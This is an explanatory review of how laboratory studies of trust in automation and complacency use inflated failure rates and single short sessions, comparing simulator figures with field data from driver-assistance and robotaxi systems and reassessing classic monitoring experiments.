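# Inflated failure rates and short sessions in laboratory studies of trust in automation

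## What do trust, complacency and failure rate mean in these studies?

Trust in automation is a person's attitude that an automated system will do its job in a situation where failure would matter. Psychologists and engineers study it because people who trust a system too much may stop watching it, and people who trust it too little may switch off something that would have helped them. Much of the evidence comes from short experiments. For example, a volunteer sits in a driving simulator for half an hour, during which the automation fails several times because the researchers scripted it to. A hypothetical commuter might use lane centring, which steers the car along the middle of its lane, and adaptive cruise control, which holds a set speed and keeps a gap to the car ahead. She may go half a year without a serious failure. Findings about the volunteer may not hold for the commuter, and to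 check, researchers must first define the main terms and decide how to count a failure.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In *Trust in automation*, a review on which most later models build, Lee and See (2004) defined trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" under uncertainty and vulnerability. The agent can be a machine or another person. They distinguished trust from reliance, which is the behaviour of leaving a task to the automation. They linked the two using a model from social psychology, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour as far as circumstances allow. An operator may therefore trust a system fully and still work by hand, because there is no time to switch it on or because doing so takes more effort than it saves.

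People can also fail to monitor automation that they don't trust. Suppose the commuter rates her car's steering two out of seven on a trust questionnaire, because it once wandered where the lane markings had worn away. The next morning she looks down at her phone for six seconds to read a message. Her trust is low, but for those six seconds she relies on the car completely. In *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, Merritt, Ako-Brew and colleagues (2019) argued that other demands can draw attention away from monitoring even when trust is low. They based this on earlier research on workload and did not observe it themselves (their 475 online respondents only said how often they would check a system in imagined scenarios). The argument is still plausible, and it means that a drop in trust ratings after a failure is not by itself evidence that people then watch the road more, so researchers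 also have to measure where people look.

Calibration is how closely trust matches what the system can do. Trust that exceeds the system's capability is overtrust, which Lee and See linked to misuse. In one of their cases, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, and the crew let the ship drift off course for 24 hours until it ran aground. Trust that falls short of capability leads to disuse, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them. In *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems*, Lucas, Becerik-Gerber and Roll (2024) described calibration as the accuracy of a trust judgement, the gap between how trustworthy someone believes a system to be and how trustworthy it is.

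*The more you know* (Kraus et al., 2019) sets an even higher ideal for automated driving, which is that trust should correspond exactly to the system's objective capabilities and actual performance. This is hard to test because a trust rating of five out of seven has no equivalent in failures per hour. Researchers can show fairly easily that trust rises and falls with reliability, but it is much harder to show that trust is at the right level. Lee and See used a separate term, resolution, for how finely trust distinguishes between levels of capability. When resolution is poor, a large change in the system's capability changes a person's trust very little.

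### Complacency

Definitions of complacency vary, but Merritt and colleagues found that they generally share three parts. A person is monitoring an automated system, does so less often than some standard requires, and performance suffers as a result because the person misses a failure, responds to it late or acts on a false indication.

The third part has caused trouble because researchers who infer complacency only from a missed failure define it partly by its own supposed effect. Merritt and colleagues noted that this looks circular. The commuter who reads her message on an empty, straight road would count as attentive because nothing went wrong. Some researchers therefore prefer to compare how often people check the system with how often they should.

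That second approach needs an optimal rate of checking, which depends on how often the system fails, how much harm a missed failure does and what else the person has to do. A glance every ten seconds is probably too infrequent for a machine that fails every few minutes. It may be sensible for a machine that fails once a year, unless that failure happens at motorway speed. Merritt and colleagues similarly argued that giving more attention to a competing manual task may be rational when the automation is highly reliable. The same pattern of glances could therefore count as complacent in an experiment with frequent failures and as reasonable in ordinary use, or the reverse if the stakes differ enough.

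Complacency, as Parasuraman and Manzey describe it in their review of the experimental literature, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), appears under multiple-task load, when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. Eye-tracking studies that Merritt and colleagues reviewed fit this account. Operators who missed automation errors had looked less at the display of the automated process. Moving that display to the centre of the screen did not fix the problem, which suggests that the cause is how people divide their attention and not merely where they look.

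### Reliability and failure rate

Reliability is the share of events that the automation handles correctly. A failure rate counts failures per event, per hour or per kilometre, and the figure means little until the unit is known. To get from a share per event to a rate per hour, one needs the number of events in an hour:

failures per hour = (1 − reliability) × events per hour

A laboratory task with ten events an hour and a reliability of 90% produces one failure an hour. A car that handles 500 curves, braking vehicles and merging lanes an hour with a reliability of 99.9% produces one failure every two hours. The laboratory system fails a hundred times as often per event, but only twice as often per hour. The failure rate per kilometre also depends on speed. One failure every two hours is one per 200 km on an open motorway at 100 km/h and one per 40 km in slow traffic at 20 km/h.

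The number of events depends partly on what someone chooses to count as an event. In a computer task, the experimenter decides this. Driving doesn't divide naturally into events, and an engineer who counted every steering correction as one would get a reliability very close to 100% for almost any car that stays on the road.

The choice of unit also matters because different psychological effects may depend on different units. People tend to miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. This is the prevalence effect, and it concerns the share of events that need a response. People also get worse at detecting targets as a watch goes on, which is called the vigilance decrement and concerns time spent watching. An experiment could match ordinary use on one of these measures and differ greatly on the other.

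In the simulator study *Predicting takeover response to silent automated vehicle failures* (Mole, Pekkanen and colleagues, 2020), each trial lasted 15 seconds and contained a steering failure, though some were negligible. Reliability was therefore zero when counted by trial, and the failure rate was 240 per hour of simulated driving. This design suited the researchers' aim of collecting many responses to failures of varying severity, but the failure rate does not represent real cars. At the other extreme, *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem*, a review of how operators lose touch with the systems they supervise, mentions systems that fail once in 10 million hours of use, or more than 1,100 years of continuous running. No single operator could learn such a rate from experience, and according to the review, operators of these systems tend to underestimate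 the possibility of error.

The commuter has a milder form of the same problem. If she drives with the automation for an hour on each of 125 working days and meets no serious failure, her record is still statistically compatible, at the usual 95% level, with a true rate of about one failure in 42 hours, assuming that failures occur independently and at a constant rate. After half a year without a serious failure, she still can't tell whether the next one is weeks or decades away.

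### Silent failures, takeover requests and chosen interventions

Mole and colleagues distinguished two ways in which control returns to the driver. In the first, the car detects that it is reaching a limit and warns the driver in advance with a takeover request. In the second, called a silent failure, the system malfunctions, reaches a limit that its sensors do not register or misclassifies something on the road, and the driver has to notice the failure without a warning.

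A takeover request can be hard to miss. In *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, a simulator study of drivers who wake from sleep, the request combined a red steering-wheel symbol, the words "Please take over!", a repeated tone and a voice that gave the driver 30 seconds. The amount of warning varies with the cause. In *Model-based estimation of the state of vehicle automation*, drivers had 45 seconds when the car approached the end of the automated stretch of road, and eight seconds when something unexpected happened, such as the loss of sensors. The end of the automated stretch is a system limit, which is a situation that the system was not designed to handle and that it announces with a takeover request. A driver who receives ten such requests learns that the car gives warning, but learns very little about what happens when it doesn't.

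Engineers and drivers can also disagree about what a failure is. The driving automation standard from the engineering body SAE International, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), uses "system failure" only for malfunctions, not for brief lapses caused by the inherent design limits of a driver-support feature. If lane centring loses a faint line for two seconds in a bend, an engineer who follows the standard records no system failure. But the driver experiences the car drifting without warning, which counts as a silent failure in studies of monitoring.

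Drivers also intervene by choice. They switch the automation off to change lanes, to leave the motorway or because they feel like driving, and under SAE International's standard they may do so at any time while using driver-support features. The car can also end the assistance for reasons unrelated to any fault. *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* describes lockouts that follow when the monitoring system classifies the driver as inattentive. A log of disengagements is therefore a poor count of failures until someone sorts it by cause.

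### What the driver must do at each level

SAE International divides driving automation into six levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full, under all conditions that a driver could manage). Only levels 1 to 4 matter here.

- At Level 1 the driver either steers or controls the speed, whichever the system does not do, and supervises the system's share.
- At Level 2, partial automation, the system does both, and the driver must watch the road and the system throughout and step in at once when needed.
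- At Level 3 the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must be ready to take over when a takeover request comes or when the vehicle has an evident fault.
- At Level 4 nobody has to take over, because within its operating conditions the system can bring the car to a safe stop by itself.

The commuter is at Level 2. SAE International states her duty in its plain-language *SAE J3016 visual chart* (2021): "You must constantly supervise these support features". It also notes that a driver who fails to monitor the road still has the role of driver, so she keeps this duty even when she neglects it.

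This affects which experiments can provide evidence about complacency. A Level 3 driver only has to be receptive, and SAE International illustrates the difference between receptivity and monitoring with a ringing telephone, which people notice without having monitored it. A Level 3 driver who reads a text is using the system as intended. If she then takes over slowly, the delay may be dangerous, but it is not evidence that she monitored too little, because she was not required to monitor the road. A Level 2 driver who reads a text has neglected her task. Simulator studies of takeover requests mostly concern Level 3, whereas the commuter's problem occurs at Level 2.

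### A typical experiment

The experiment in *Highly automated driving* (Schnebelen, Mars and colleagues, 2025) shows the usual pattern. It used 118 drivers aged 20 to 60 and a simulated Level 3 car. After an explanation of the system, the drivers practised for eight minutes in manual driving, with two trials of switching the automation on and off in harmless situations. In the main drive, they drove manually for a minute, activated the automation, and a minute later began reading a text on a side screen. After about six minutes of reading, the vehicle ahead changed lanes, revealing a stationary car, and the takeover request sounded. The driver had eight seconds before reaching the obstacle, and two faster cars were coming up in the next lane. The researchers recorded whether the driver hit anything. The whole simulator part took about half an hour.

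Each participant received one takeover request in the main drive, after about seven minutes of automated driving, which is a rate of between eight and nine an hour. The participants had also rehearsed taking over shortly before. The researchers chose a scenario in which 59% of drivers in an earlier study had collided, because it divided people into two groups of similar size. This is a good way to find out which abilities help in an emergency, but the 59% is not an estimate of how often takeovers would end in a crash on the road.

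Computer-based experiments follow a similar plan. *Lessons lost nothing can go wrong automation induced complacency* (2021) describes one in which 40 undergraduates watched an automated system for failures while they managed fuel and kept a target on track by hand. They did this in two 40-minute sessions a day apart. The manual tasks are meant to compete for attention, and researchers usually measure the share of failures that people detect and how long they take to detect them.

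Most such studies add a questionnaire, and what it measures varies. One item that Merritt and colleagues used, "I usually trust machines until there is a reason not to", measures a general disposition rather than trust in the system being tested. Scales of "complacency potential" also measure attitudes. They predict behaviour inconsistently, so a high score is weak evidence that someone will miss a failure. Among the 40 undergraduates, those the researchers classed as high in complacency did worse at monitoring. Lee and See cited a 1993 experiment with the opposite result. When reliability stayed constant, people high in complacency potential detected 53.4% of the failures, and the others detected 18.7%.

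In driving studies the behavioural measure is often takeover time, the interval between the warning or the failure and the driver's response. Mole and colleagues objected that the same reaction time can be safe on a wide, straight road and too slow in a bend. They measured how much time the driver had left:

time left at takeover = time until the car would leave the lane − reaction time

If a steering fault would carry the car over the edge in 4.7 seconds and the driver responds after 2 seconds, the driver has 2.7 seconds left. Drivers reacted more slowly to mild faults than to severe ones, so a long reaction time in such a study can be due to either a gentle drift or an inattentive driver.

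## How much more often does automation fail in experiments than in use?

Automation in a laboratory experiment often fails between 5 and 50 times an hour, while a mature system in use may run for hundreds or thousands of hours between serious failures. The gap shrinks, and may vanish, if each time a driver takes over counts as a failure, because drivers of partial automation take over several times in an ordinary drive.

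### Rates in the laboratory

Much of the research on complacency goes back to a flight-simulation study that Raja Parasuraman and colleagues published in 1993. Volunteers did some flying tasks by hand while an automated system monitored the engines. The engines malfunctioned 16 times in each ten-minute block, and the system missed 2 of these malfunctions for some volunteers and 7 for others. The system therefore failed 6 or 21 times in a 30-minute session, a rate of 12 or 42 failures an hour.

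Researchers who study decision aids, where software recommends an answer and a person accepts or rejects it, usually report an error rate per trial. Rates of 10 to 30% are common. If each trial takes 20 seconds, that is 18 to 54 errors an hour.

Driving simulators tend to have lower rates. *From Overtrust to Distrust* (2025) describes an experiment with 26 students in a simulated Level 3 car. A five-minute practice block included one takeover request. In the main part, the students searched for targets on a tablet while the car drove. Four more requests interrupted this task, for a disabled vehicle, roadworks, a motorway exit and a pedestrian stepping into the road. The session lasted about 50 minutes, so the four requests came to 4.8 an hour, or 6 an hour with the practice request. The rate per hour of automated driving was higher, because paperwork, questionnaires and breaks took up part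 of the session. The car announced all these events, and the motorway exit was closer to a planned handover than to a failure.

### Rates in the field

A prototype on real roads can fail about as often as the car in that simulator. In *Disengagement Analysis and Field Tests*, Seegert, Oefinger and colleagues (2026) tested a research van running open-source Level 4 software on a 9.9 km suburban route. A disengagement was any unplanned switch to manual control that a safety driver or remote operator made to change the van's path or speed. The van had 30 disengagements in 236 km and 378 minutes of automated driving, which is 4.76 an hour, or one every 7.9 km.

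Those 30 events differed greatly in how dangerous they were. In two, the link between software and vehicle broke while the van was steering, and the van nearly hit the edge of the road. In others, the van had stopped safely behind a parked vehicle and could not find a way round it. In six, the safety driver intervened although, according to the logs, the software was working correctly. The rate of 4.76 an hour includes all of these events, but only some of them resemble the failures that researchers script in studies of complacency.

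Robotaxi companies report far lower rates. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) uses the reports that companies testing autonomous cars in California file with the state's Department of Motor Vehicles. In 2020 Waymo reported 21 disengagements in 628,839 miles, or one per 29,945 miles (about 48,200 km). According to the same work, the distance between disengagements roughly doubled over four years, to around 60,000 miles. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, took a similar figure of about one disengagement per 50,000 miles for the best systems from California's 2021 report.

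These numbers should be read cautiously because companies have interpreted "disengagement" differently. Seegert and colleagues cite research on the California reports in which rates ranged from one disengagement per 5,000 miles to three per mile, a 15,000-fold difference. Some of that difference reflects how well the cars drive, but critics of the reports also point to an ambiguous definition and inconsistent reporting.

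*Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* gives industry estimates that only 2 to 8% of critical disengagements would have ended in a collision if nobody had stepped in. At one disengagement per 60,000 miles, this would mean a potential collision every 750,000 to 3 million miles. That probably overstates how often collisions would have happened, because it applies a percentage for critical disengagements to all disengagements.

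More recent figures are mostly counts of harmful incidents. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) estimates that automated driving systems in the United States had about 5.4 incidents per million miles in 2025, down from about 9.4 in 2024. The estimate includes incidents the automation did not cause and leaves out failures that ended harmlessly. The cars also do not depend on a supervising driver, so the estimate can't serve as a failure rate for the commuter's Level 2 system.

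Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 system on sale. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (2026) reproduces Tesla's own figure of about 5.1 million miles per major collision away from motorways with the system engaged. Tesla compares this with about 0.7 million miles for a US benchmark, although that benchmark includes many older cars without safety technology. A larger problem is that the collision rate doesn't measure how often the system fails, because a collision occurs only when neither the system nor the driver prevents it. If every collision began with a system failure, and drivers caught 99 out of every 100 such failures, dangerous failures would occur about once in 51,000 miles, a hundred times as often as collisions.

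For monitoring jobs outside driving, Craig estimated in 1984 that workers met a critical event about once every two weeks, or once every 80 working hours in a 40-hour week. The estimate is old and covers varied jobs, so it can only indicate an order of magnitude, but it describes the work of watching for rare events more directly than a crash rate does.

The table below gives these figures in common units. The last three rows are converted from distances, assuming an average speed of 40 km/h.

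| Setting | What counts as an event | Published figure | Rate in hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight simulation, 1993 | Failures of the automated monitoring | 6 or 21 in 30 minutes | 12 or 42 an hour |
| Level 3 driving simulator, 2025 | Takeover requests | 4 in about 50 minutes | 4.8 an hour |
| Open-source Level 4 prototype, 2026 | Unplanned interventions | 30 in 378 minutes | 4.8 an hour |
| Monitoring jobs, 1984 estimate | Critical events | 1 in two weeks | 1 in 80 hours |
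| Waymo test cars in California, 2020 | Reported disengagements | 1 in 29,945 miles | 1 in about 1,200 hours |
| US automated driving systems, 2025 | Incidents | 5.4 per million miles | 1 in about 7,500 hours |
| Tesla FSD (Supervised), off motorways | Major collisions | 1 in 5.1 million miles | 1 in about 200,000 hours |

On these figures, automation in the 1993 simulation failed roughly 1,000 to 3,400 times as often as Craig's workers encountered a critical event. Students in the driving simulator encountered takeover requests about 5,800 times as often as Waymo's test cars disengaged in 2020. Both ratios are rough because each compares different tasks and different kinds of event, but more accurate assumptions about speed or the working week would still leave them far above one.

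### Drivers of partial automation take over all the time

*ADAS-TO* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collected 15,659 takeovers by 327 drivers of Level 2 cars, mostly in North America. It counted a takeover whenever the driver assistance had been on for at least a second and then went off for at least a second. The count therefore includes drivers who braked for a red light or turned into a side street, as well as drivers whose car had lost the lane markings.

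The driver's first action was to brake in 39.6% of the takeovers, to steer in 25.3% and to press the accelerator in 13.5%. In another 13.7%, the researchers detected no action on the wheel or pedals and classed the change as a disengagement by the system. That rule would apparently also count a driver's press of a cancel button as a system disengagement, so the true share may be below 13.7%.

The 87 hours of video in the dataset cannot be used to estimate an hourly takeover rate, because the researchers kept only a 20-second clip around each takeover. Dividing takeovers by hours of video would give 180 an hour however rare takeovers were. *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving* (Wang and Zhou, 2026) describes a later edition that allows a better estimate, with 16,446 takeovers from 2,585 drives, or an average of 6.4 per drive. The average over all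 drives must be lower, because a drive without a takeover produces no clip.

Wang and Zhou then removed unclear cases and takeovers that led into a turn, a lane change or a stop at a traffic light or stop sign. This left 6,206 takeovers, or 2.4 per drive. If we assume, for illustration, that a typical drive lasted half an hour, drivers would take over nearly 13 times an hour in total and 4.8 times an hour outside planned manoeuvres. Both rates are in the same range as the laboratory rates, and a somewhat longer or shorter drive would not change the comparison much.

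Most of these takeovers were undramatic. Wang and colleagues found that the car was a median of 16 cm from the centre of its lane and, when closing on a vehicle ahead, a median of 14.9 seconds from reaching it. They found 285 critical cases, 1.8% of all takeovers, in which a collision was less than 3 seconds away or the gap to the vehicle ahead was under 0.8 seconds.

Even these 285 cases are not a count of failures, because a gap can shrink to 0.8 seconds when another car cuts in or the driver presses the accelerator. The criteria also concern only the vehicle ahead, so they would miss a car drifting towards a barrier on an empty road, the kind of silent failure that matters most for complacency.

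The sample is also unusual. The recordings come from cars with a device that runs openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system. The device either drove the car or logged the manufacturer's own system. People who install such a device are probably more interested in automation than most car owners. Ten drivers contributed 40.4% of the clips in the March edition, while the median driver contributed 15. The average of 6.4 takeovers per drive may therefore reflect how a few enthusiasts drive more than how the hypothetical commuter would.

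Logs also do not record why a driver took over. *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving* (2024) makes this objection to earlier work in which researchers annotated 428 disengagements by 14 drivers of Super Cruise, Cadillac's Level 2 system. The researchers could describe how the car moved and whether the driver switched the system back on, but not why the driver had taken over. Wang and colleagues tried to separate planned takeovers from forced ones with a set of rules. The rules matched the judgement of four experts in 84% of 500 clips, and most disagreements concerned borderline cases, such as a lane change that might have been a reaction to traffic.

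Drivers also often act before anyone can know whether the system would have failed. In 65.6% of the braking or steering takeovers that Wang and Zhou kept, the driver had begun to act before the assistance switched off. Suppose the commuter sees brake lights ahead and brakes before her car does. The car may have been about to brake, or it may not have detected the other vehicle. She is safe either way, but she doesn't find out which. In a laboratory, the researchers know that the automation failed because they scripted the failure, and the participant usually finds out too.

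Frequent takeovers therefore don't give the commuter the same experience as frequent failures in an experiment. She gets a lot of practice at resuming control, mostly when she chooses to, but hardly any at noticing an unannounced failure that would have hurt her. None of the field figures covers only such failures. If they are nearly as rare as Craig's critical events, experiments overstate their rate by a factor of hundreds or thousands, though the rate of takeovers in an experiment may be realistic.

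### Most studies last one session

Experiments also shorten the time a person spends with the system. *Where We Come from and Where We Are Going* (Frison, Forster and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 161 papers on people and driving automation from 2010 to 2018. In 152 of them (94.4%), each participant attended a single session. Five papers covered a short period, such as a week, and three looked at long-term effects, in some cases through surveys rather than by observing driving. Driving simulators provided the automation in 71% of the papers. The reviewers searched only three journals and three conferences, which they picked after asking 21 colleagues where they published, so the percentages may not hold for the whole field.

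Later evidence points the same way. The UK Department for Transport's *Understanding Human Factors in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (March 2026) covers 59 studies of Level 2 systems with data from 2017 onwards. Thirty involved real driving and 21 used simulators. The reviewers found that many relied on a single drive or another short exposure, but gave no count. Only five followed drivers over extended periods of everyday use. The reviewers favoured real-world studies when choosing these 59 from the 102 that met their criteria, so road studies probably make up a smaller share of the literature than of the review.

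In a 2025 review, Nkusi and colleagues still found few studies in which the same people drove with automation repeatedly, especially partial automation. They also found, according to a short note from the Technical University of Munich (TUM), that trust depends on the order and perceived quality of a driver's experiences, not only on their duration. If that is right, longer sessions would only partly solve the problem. Participants in a four-hour experiment in which automation fails every ten minutes would still never experience months without a failure.

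### Why researchers make automation fail so often

The main reason is that an experiment at a natural failure rate would usually produce no failures to study. Suppose a system fails once in 100 hours and 40 people each drive with it for one hour. The expected number of failures is

40 people × 1 hour × 1/100 failures per hour = 0.4 failures

If failures occur independently and at a constant rate, there is a 67% chance that nobody in the experiment experiences one. The 40 people would have to drive for 4,000 hours in total to average one failure each. Even then, about 15 would experience none, because some others would experience two or more.

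Engineers who test autonomous cars have the same problem. Liu and Feng call it the curse of rarity, because the events of interest are so rare that most of the data contain little information about them. They note that a car as safe as a human driver would drive around 100 million miles, on average, before being involved in a fatal event.

A researcher can avoid the long wait by scripting a single failure for every participant. Each person's hour then contributes one observation, which is whether the person noticed the failure in time. But a yes-or-no answer carries little information, so the researcher needs many people. Suppose 60% of the participants detect the failure under one condition and 80% under another. A common standard is to accept a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and to require an 80% chance of finding a difference that exists. The usual approximation gives

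people per group ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.6 × 0.4 + 0.8 × 0.2) / (0.8 − 0.6)² ≈ 78

The values 1.96 and 0.84 come from the normal distribution and correspond to a 5% significance level and 80% power. Other versions of the formula give up to 82 people per group, so the experiment needs about 80 per group, or 160 in total. At the natural rate of one failure in 100 hours, 160 failures, one per person, would take about 16,000 hours of driving.

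Few studies are that large. Most of the simulator studies in the Department for Transport's review had between about 20 and 80 participants in total, and the reviewers found no reported power analyses, which check whether a sample is big enough. By the same formula, if one group of 20 detects 60% of failures, a study has a reasonable chance of finding a difference only if the other group of 20 detects about 94%. It could easily miss a smaller difference that still matters on the road.

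Several failures per person make a small sample go further. Ten failures do not count as ten independent observations, because an attentive person tends to notice most of them and an inattentive person tends to miss most of them. If the correlation between two answers from the same person is 0.2, ten failures are worth

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.2) ≈ 3.6 independent observations

About 22 people per group would then be enough, instead of about 80. *From Overtrust to Distrust* similarly relied on repetition. Its power analysis, for a medium-sized effect in two groups with four takeover requests each, required only 24 people. An experimenter with a simulator, a small budget and a term to recruit students has good reason to choose this design.

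Engineers also raise the rate of rare events, but they can correct for it. In importance sampling, which Liu and Feng describe, a simulation produces dangerous situations more often than they occur on the road, and the engineers then weight the results to recover the natural rate. If a car cuts in dangerously 1,000 times as often in the simulation, for example, each resulting crash counts as a thousandth of a crash. This works as long as the software's response to a situation doesn't depend on how often the situation comes up, but a person's response may depend on that. Someone who has met ten failures in the past hour may be watching for another, while someone who has met none in six months may be reading a message. A researcher who has observed only the first person can't use weighting to work out what the second would do.

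## Do people still monitor badly when the automation fails only once?

People still monitor badly when the automation fails only once in a half-hour laboratory session, at least when they have other work to do. The best-known test, *Monitoring an Automated System for a Single Failure* (Molloy and Parasuraman, 1996), found that students who also had two manual tasks missed the single failure in about four sessions in ten. But the students had encountered eight failures in training, and none had watched the automation for more than half an hour when it failed. It is therefore unclear how far the result applies to a driver whose car's automation has worked for months.

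### The 1993 experiment

Molloy and Parasuraman were replying to criticism of their earlier work. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) ran two experiments with 40 people, using the flight simulation described in the previous section. In the full version, the volunteers did three tasks at the same time. They kept a target on track by hand, managed the fuel, and watched the engines for malfunctions the automated system had missed. They did this for four 30-minute sessions.

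For some volunteers, the automation handled a constant share of engine malfunctions, either 87.5% or 56%. Over the four sessions, it failed 24 times at the higher reliability and 84 times at the lower. For other volunteers, its reliability alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

After about 20 minutes, people using automation with constant reliability were detecting substantially fewer of its failures than people using automation whose reliability alternated. Parasuraman and colleagues concluded that constant reliability had made the first group complacent. That group included people using the less reliable system, so frequent failures may do little to keep people attentive if they come at a steady rate.

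The effect depended on whether people had other tasks. When they had only the engines to monitor, they detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the automation's reliability was constant. In their 1997 review of how people use and misuse automation, Parasuraman and Riley therefore listed workload and the automation's reliability and consistency among the factors that affect monitoring.

### The objection to frequent failures

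Critics objected that the failure rate was artificially high. Even the better system missed about 12% of engine malfunctions, and malfunctions occurred 96 times an hour, far more often than any pilot would see.

Frequent failures could bias the result in either direction. People who see a failure every few minutes may treat failures as routine and settle for catching some of them, in which case they might respond much better to a single, surprising failure. But frequent failures also remind people that the automation needs checking, and without those reminders they might monitor even less. An experiment with frequent failures cannot distinguish between these possibilities.

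In the 1980s, Robert Mackie, who worked on vigilance in military and industrial settings, had more broadly doubted that laboratory findings about vigilance applied to real monitoring jobs, partly because experimenters presented signals far more often than operators meet them at work. According to Grier (2003), a study of the mental effort that vigilance tasks demand, typically 2 to 5% of the events on a display in laboratory research are signals that need a response, and the share may be lower in real jobs. On a display that shows 30 events a minute, that is 36 to 90 signals an hour. Craig's estimate for monitoring jobs, mentioned earlier, was one critical event in 80 hours.

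Loeb and Binford had already shown, in a listening study published in 1970, that an experiment could work with only one signal per session. The task involved no automation, so the study could not test for complacency, but Molloy and Parasuraman used a similar approach in their reply.

### One failure in each session

Molloy and Parasuraman divided 36 students into three groups of 12. One group did all three flight tasks at once. Another monitored the same engine display but had no other tasks. The third did a simple visual vigilance task instead of the flight simulation. Everyone had two 30-minute sessions with one failure in each, either in the first ten minutes or in the last ten. The researchers compared detection in these sessions with detection in a five-minute practice block without automation.

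The counts in the table are inferred from the published percentages and the 24 failures in each group (two for each of 12 people). The last column gives an approximate 95% confidence interval for each detection rate under automation, calculated as if the 24 observations were independent.

| Group | Detected in manual practice | Detected under automation | Count | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
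| All three flight tasks | 83% | 58% | 14 of 24 | 39–76% |
| Engine monitoring only | 100% | 88% | 21 of 24 | 69–96% |
| Simple visual task | 83% | 42% | 10 of 24 | 24–61% |

Detection fell by 25 percentage points among students who did all three tasks and by 41 points in the simple task. The fall of 12 points among students who only monitored the engines was not statistically significant.

More students detected the failure in the first ten minutes than in the last ten, both in the group with three tasks and the group with the simple task. Students who only monitored the engines did equally well in both periods.

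These results are good evidence that the frequent failures in experiments are not the only cause of poor monitoring. The students with three tasks missed 10 of 24 failures, and they should have missed fewer if people reliably notice a failure because it is rare and surprising.

### How strong is this evidence?

The groups were small. A detection rate of 58% based on 24 failures is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 40% to 75%, and the real uncertainty is probably larger because each student contributed two observations. By the sample-size formula used earlier, a good chance of detecting a true difference between 100% and 88% would require nearly 60 people per group. The formula is rough near 100%, and comparing the same people twice can require fewer. The students who only monitored the engines may therefore have become worse at it, even though the difference was not significant.

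A more serious problem is the comparison with manual practice. The students monitored by hand for five minutes and with automation for 30, so fatigue or boredom could explain part of the difference. *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a National Academies chapter written with tank crews in mind, reports that performance in many vigilance tasks stops declining after 20 to 35 minutes, and that at least half of the loss occurs in the first 15. People monitoring the engines by hand might also have missed a malfunction near the end of a half-hour session. The researchers would have needed a group that monitored by hand for 30 minutes to find out how much of the drop was due to automation.

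The students had also seen eight failures during training, which probably improved their detection. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes several experiments in which people who first practised with frequent signals did better in a later test than people who had practised with rare ones, whether signals in the test were frequent or rare. If the same holds for automation failures, the students' detection rate of 58% is likely to be higher than the rate for people with no recent experience of failure. The training therefore somewhat strengthens the evidence that people monitor poorly, but it also means that the experiment did not test people who had never seen the automation fail.

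Each student met two failures after training, one per session. Half of the 24 observations in each group therefore came from people who had already been through a session with a failure, whether or not they had noticed it. Only the other 12 could show how people respond to a first failure in the main experiment.

The failure rate was much lower than in 1993 but still high compared with real use. One failure in 30 minutes is two an hour, 160 times Craig's rate. The students had also seen at most half an hour of faultless automation in a session before it failed, whereas the hypothetical commuter has seen 125 hours, 250 times as much.

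The decline that the experiment measured does not simply continue as faultless hours add up. The commuter gets out of the car every day, so she should mostly recover from the tiredness or boredom of one drive before the next, but she keeps what she has learned about the car. The difference between early and late failures in the experiment is some evidence about the effect of a watch's length, and half an hour is long enough to capture most of that effect, but it is little evidence about what someone learns from months without a failure.

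Students are also not professional operators. Their inexperience may matter less than it seems, because *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* found complacency in both novices and experts and concluded that simple practice does not overcome it. But students who miss an engine malfunction in a simulator are in no danger, while a pilot or driver who misses a failure could be killed. The 58% is therefore more useful as a sign that people miss single failures than as an estimate of how many they would miss at work.

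### Does a single task protect people?

The commuter seems to resemble the students who detected 88% of failures, because her main task is to watch the road and the system. In both experiments, people who only had to monitor the engines did well.

But the students with the simple visual task also had only one thing to do, and they had the worst results, so having a single task is evidently not enough to ensure good monitoring. The engine display may have held people's attention better than the simple one, but the two tasks differed in so many ways that the experiment can't show which difference mattered.

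Other vigilance research gives no clear answer about complexity, since a more complicated display can either prevent a decline in performance or speed it up, depending on the task. *Vigilance and Target Detection* describes experiments by Adams and colleagues in which people watched between 6 and 36 sources of signals for several hours. Their performance declined little or not at all, though they missed a fair number of signals throughout. Jerison, however, found that people watching three displays got worse from the first signal onwards.

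It is equally hard to say whether driving on an empty motorway is more like monitoring the engine display or doing the simple task. A driver has much less to look at on a quiet road at night than in dense traffic. The commuter can also give herself a second task by picking up her phone, which makes her situation closer to that of the students with three tasks.

### An earlier experiment with a better comparison

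*A Comparison of Detection Efficiency on an Air Traffic Control Monitoring Task* (Thackray and Touchstone, 1989) had already compared people with and without automation over equally long sessions. Thackray and Touchstone worked for the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which was planning to give air traffic controllers computer aids that would warn of possible conflicts between aircraft. They wanted to know whether controllers would still notice the few conflicts that these aids missed.

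Forty university students watched a simulated radar screen for two hours. It showed 16 aircraft, each labeled with its altitude and speed, on two flight paths. The students looked for two kinds of event. In one, three Xs replaced an altitude, which was easy to see. In the other, two aircraft on the same path had the same altitude, which the students could discover only by comparing labels. Either kind disappeared after 90 seconds if nobody responded.

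Half of the students had an aid that alerted them when two aircraft were at the same altitude. It missed two of the 24 such events, one about a quarter of an hour into the session and one near the end. It therefore failed once an hour, or in about 8% of the events. The other students saw the same events without an aid.

| Conflict missed by the aid | Mean detection time with the aid | Mean detection time without it |
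|---|---|---|
| Near the beginning | 28.2 s | 14.1 s |
| Near the end | 26.0 s | 23.9 s |

Students with the aid took twice as long as students without it to notice the first conflict the aid missed. For the second missed conflict, the difference was small and not statistically significant. Thackray and Touchstone had predicted that the difference would grow over the session as students came to depend on the aid.

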